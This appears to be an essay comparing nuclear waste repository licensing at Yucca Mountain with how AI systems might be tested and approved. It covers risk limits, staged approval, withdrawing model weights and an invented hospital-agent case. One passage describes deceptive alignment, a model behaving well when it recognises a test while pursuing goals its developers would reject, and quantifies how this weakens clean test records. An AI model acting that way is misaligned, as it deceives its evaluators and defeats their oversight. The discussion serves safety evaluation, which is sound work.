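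In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report on attempts to speed up nuclear licensing to power AI, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that risk analysis includes both scientific questions and questions of public policy, such as how much risk a society will tolerate. On this view, a company that sets its own risk limit is deciding a question of public policy as well as a technical one.

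Scientists can spoil a rock sample by grinding it, as happened in the chlorine-36 study, but a repository doesn't behave better because it is being tested. An AI model may do so if it recognises the test. One possible cause is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing goals that its developers would reject. Feakins and colleagues include it among the subjects of their example safety case.

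Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, but would fail at a rate *p* in real use. Testers then see failures at a rate of only *p*(1 − *r*), so *n* clean tests support the claim that

*p* ≤ 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*)).

If the model recognises 99% of the tests, 300,000 clean tests provide no more assurance than 3,000 clean tests of a model that cannot tell tests from real use. If it recognises all of them, the clean record provides no evidence about *p*. Corrosion test results don't need to be corrected for recognition, but testers of AI systems have to estimate *r*, which is difficult if the model gives no sign that it has recognised a test.

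### Ordering a demonstration before anyone can supply it

Congress required the EPA to follow the Academy's advice, and so in effect ordered a million-year demonstration before specialists agreed that one was possible. Ewing complained that the Academy's report did not explain why an assessment was feasible or how anyone could evaluate the uncertainty. He thought that extending the period so late in the project did more than anything else to confuse the safety evaluation and damage its credibility.

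Lawmakers could do the same with AI, although current European and American laws don't require a comparable demonstration. *Taking control* proposes requiring affirmative evidence of safety, but concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If regulators applied such a law strictly, it would stop the largest projects until researchers learned how to supply the evidence, as the proposal intends. But if the government wanted the projects to continue, regulators would be under pressure to accept the best calculation available. The same law could therefore have either effect, depending on how much proof regulators demanded.

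### Finding and reversing mistakes

Many AI failures appear soon enough to correct a forecast. Suppose a developer predicts two serious incidents a year and then has five in the first three months. If the prediction were right, the chance of at least five would be about one in 6,000, so the developer would know that the forecast was almost certainly wrong.

The department could not correct its dose forecast in this way, because its monitoring underground would end before any of the projected doses occurred.

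The advantage for AI disappears when the failure is rare and catastrophic. If a developer predicts one disaster in 1,000 years and the true rate is one in 20 years, the first year still has a 95% chance of passing without one. The developer could have a long run of good years and learn that its estimate was 50 times too low only after a disaster had happened.

The department could also remove the waste before closure, although this might take about as long as building and filling the repository. A company can withdraw a model much faster if the model runs only on the company's own servers. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. The same can happen if someone steals the weights.

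An AI model is easier to withdraw than nuclear waste until its weights are published, after which it is harder. Under the NRC's rule, the Department of Energy needs specific permission for any step that would make the waste irretrievable. An AI regulator could likewise treat publishing the weights as a separate decision, and require stronger evidence for it than for running the model on the company's servers.

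### An AI approval under the repository's rules

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that maintains hospital computer systems and carries out 10,000 tasks a day, and a regulator borrows the structure of the Yucca Mountain rules to decide whether to approve it. The details of the AI approval are invented.

| Entry | Yucca Mountain | Hospital agent | What can fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | One million years | One year, or until the company changes the model or its tools | Decree |
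| Assumed user | A resident with today's habits | A hospital technician with today's habits | A survey for the habits; decree that they stay the same |
| Assumed intruder | One borehole through a package | One stolen staff account and today's methods of attack | Decree for the scenario; tests for its effects |
| Failure measure | Mean annual dose, up to 15 or 100 mrem | Mean number of unauthorised changes that interrupt patient care, up to 0.1 a year | Decree for the measure and limit; tests and judgment for the projected number |
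| Excluded events | Less than one chance in 100 million a year | Less than one chance in 10,000 a year | Decree for the cut-off; mostly judgment for the probabilities |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable expectation | Reasonable expectation | Decree |

The agent carries out 3.65 million tasks a year, so to stay within the limit it may cause a harmful change in at most one task in 36.5 million. Testing the whole system to that level would take about 110 million clean trials. The company tests three barriers separately instead:

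- In 30,000 trials the agent never attempts a harmful change, so it does so in at most about 1 task in 10,000.
- The hospital's permission system stops all 3,000 harmful changes that testers try to make, so it lets through at most about 1 in 1,000.
- Staff undo the damage in time in all 30 practice drills, so they fail at most about 1 time in 10.

Multiplying these rates gives

3,650,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 ≈ 0.04 harmful changes a year,

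which is within the limit. The company needed only about 33,000 trials, but it has assumed that each barrier works as well after the others fail as it did in its own test. The agent's mistakes may look more legitimate than the changes the testers tried. If the permission system lets through 1 in 100 of them, the result is nearly 0.4 a year and the agent fails. Unless the company can collect enough real mistakes to test this, somebody has to judge which figure is closer.

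The cut-off for excluding unlikely events is just as open to choice. The repository's cut-off of one chance in 100 million a year equals one chance in 10,000 over the first 10,000 years. When approving an AI system for one year, the regulator could copy either number, but the first is 10,000 times stricter. The company must also think of an event before it can estimate how likely that event is. Guerra and Khlaaf note that a major 1975 American study of reactor accidents overlooked several causes, including earthquakes and ageing equipment.

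It is reasonable for the regulator to decree the limit and the standard of proof, because somebody has to choose them and no experiment could show that one harmful change every ten years is acceptable. The assumption about attackers is harder to defend, because whether they will find new methods is a question of fact. The EPA held society constant because nobody could forecast it for a million years. A regulator concerned with a single year could do better, for example by making the company repeat its tests every month with the latest attack methods.

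### Responsible decisions or a substitute for knowledge

On a favourable reading, the Yucca Mountain project shows how a society can decide responsibly about something it cannot verify. The government admitted that it could not get proof in the ordinary sense. It published its rules, gave opponents a right to challenge the evidence, and required a design that kept disposal reversible for decades. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020), an intergovernmental body, describes a safety case as support for decisions at each stage of a repository's development. Digging a tunnel, loading the first waste and sealing the entrance can then be separate decisions, each made with more evidence than the last. A former Department of Energy official, writing in Scientific American, calls repository programmes "civilizational experiments in long-term responsibility".

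For AI, this reading supports approval in stages, with limited use before wide release and a way to withdraw the system if the evidence gets worse. Yucca Mountain only partly supports this approach, because the NRC never decided whether to license the repository. The project shows that a government can write rules for such a decision and gather evidence for it, but not that the decision would have been sound.

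Ewing's account supports a much less favourable reading, in which calculation took the place of knowledge. He found that the results often depend more on the assumptions than on the site. For example, if modellers assume that the canisters last a very long time, the durability of the waste inside them seems to hardly matter. He concluded that performance assessments are really qualitative, and that regulators who treat them as exact focus on the numbers instead of the strategy for safe disposal. He thought that calculating the dose 18 km away a million years from now diminished the credibility of everyone who took part.

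He wanted to use dose calculations for a few thousand years at most. For later periods, he would rely on a safety case, a compelling argument based on the merits of a well-chosen site. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-Closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013) likewise describes arguments that typically cover hundreds of thousands of years.

Some AI developers have started to write safety cases too, but arguing in words isn't necessarily more honest than giving a number. Nevada could attack the department's calculation because it contained definite claims, such as that nearly every package would have a working drip shield above it. An argument that a risk is "low" gives opponents less to refute. Ewing's long-term case would also rest on the properties of old, stable rock, and AI developers have nothing similar to rely on.

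His advice about barriers is easier to apply to AI. He imagines a repository with a compliance period of 2,000 years and canisters that last 5,000. The canisters alone would be enough, but he would still require the repository to meet the limit without them. The hospital agent would fail that test. By the company's own figures, there would be about 37 harmful changes a year without the permission system and nearly 0.4 without the staff's repairs, against a limit of 0.1.
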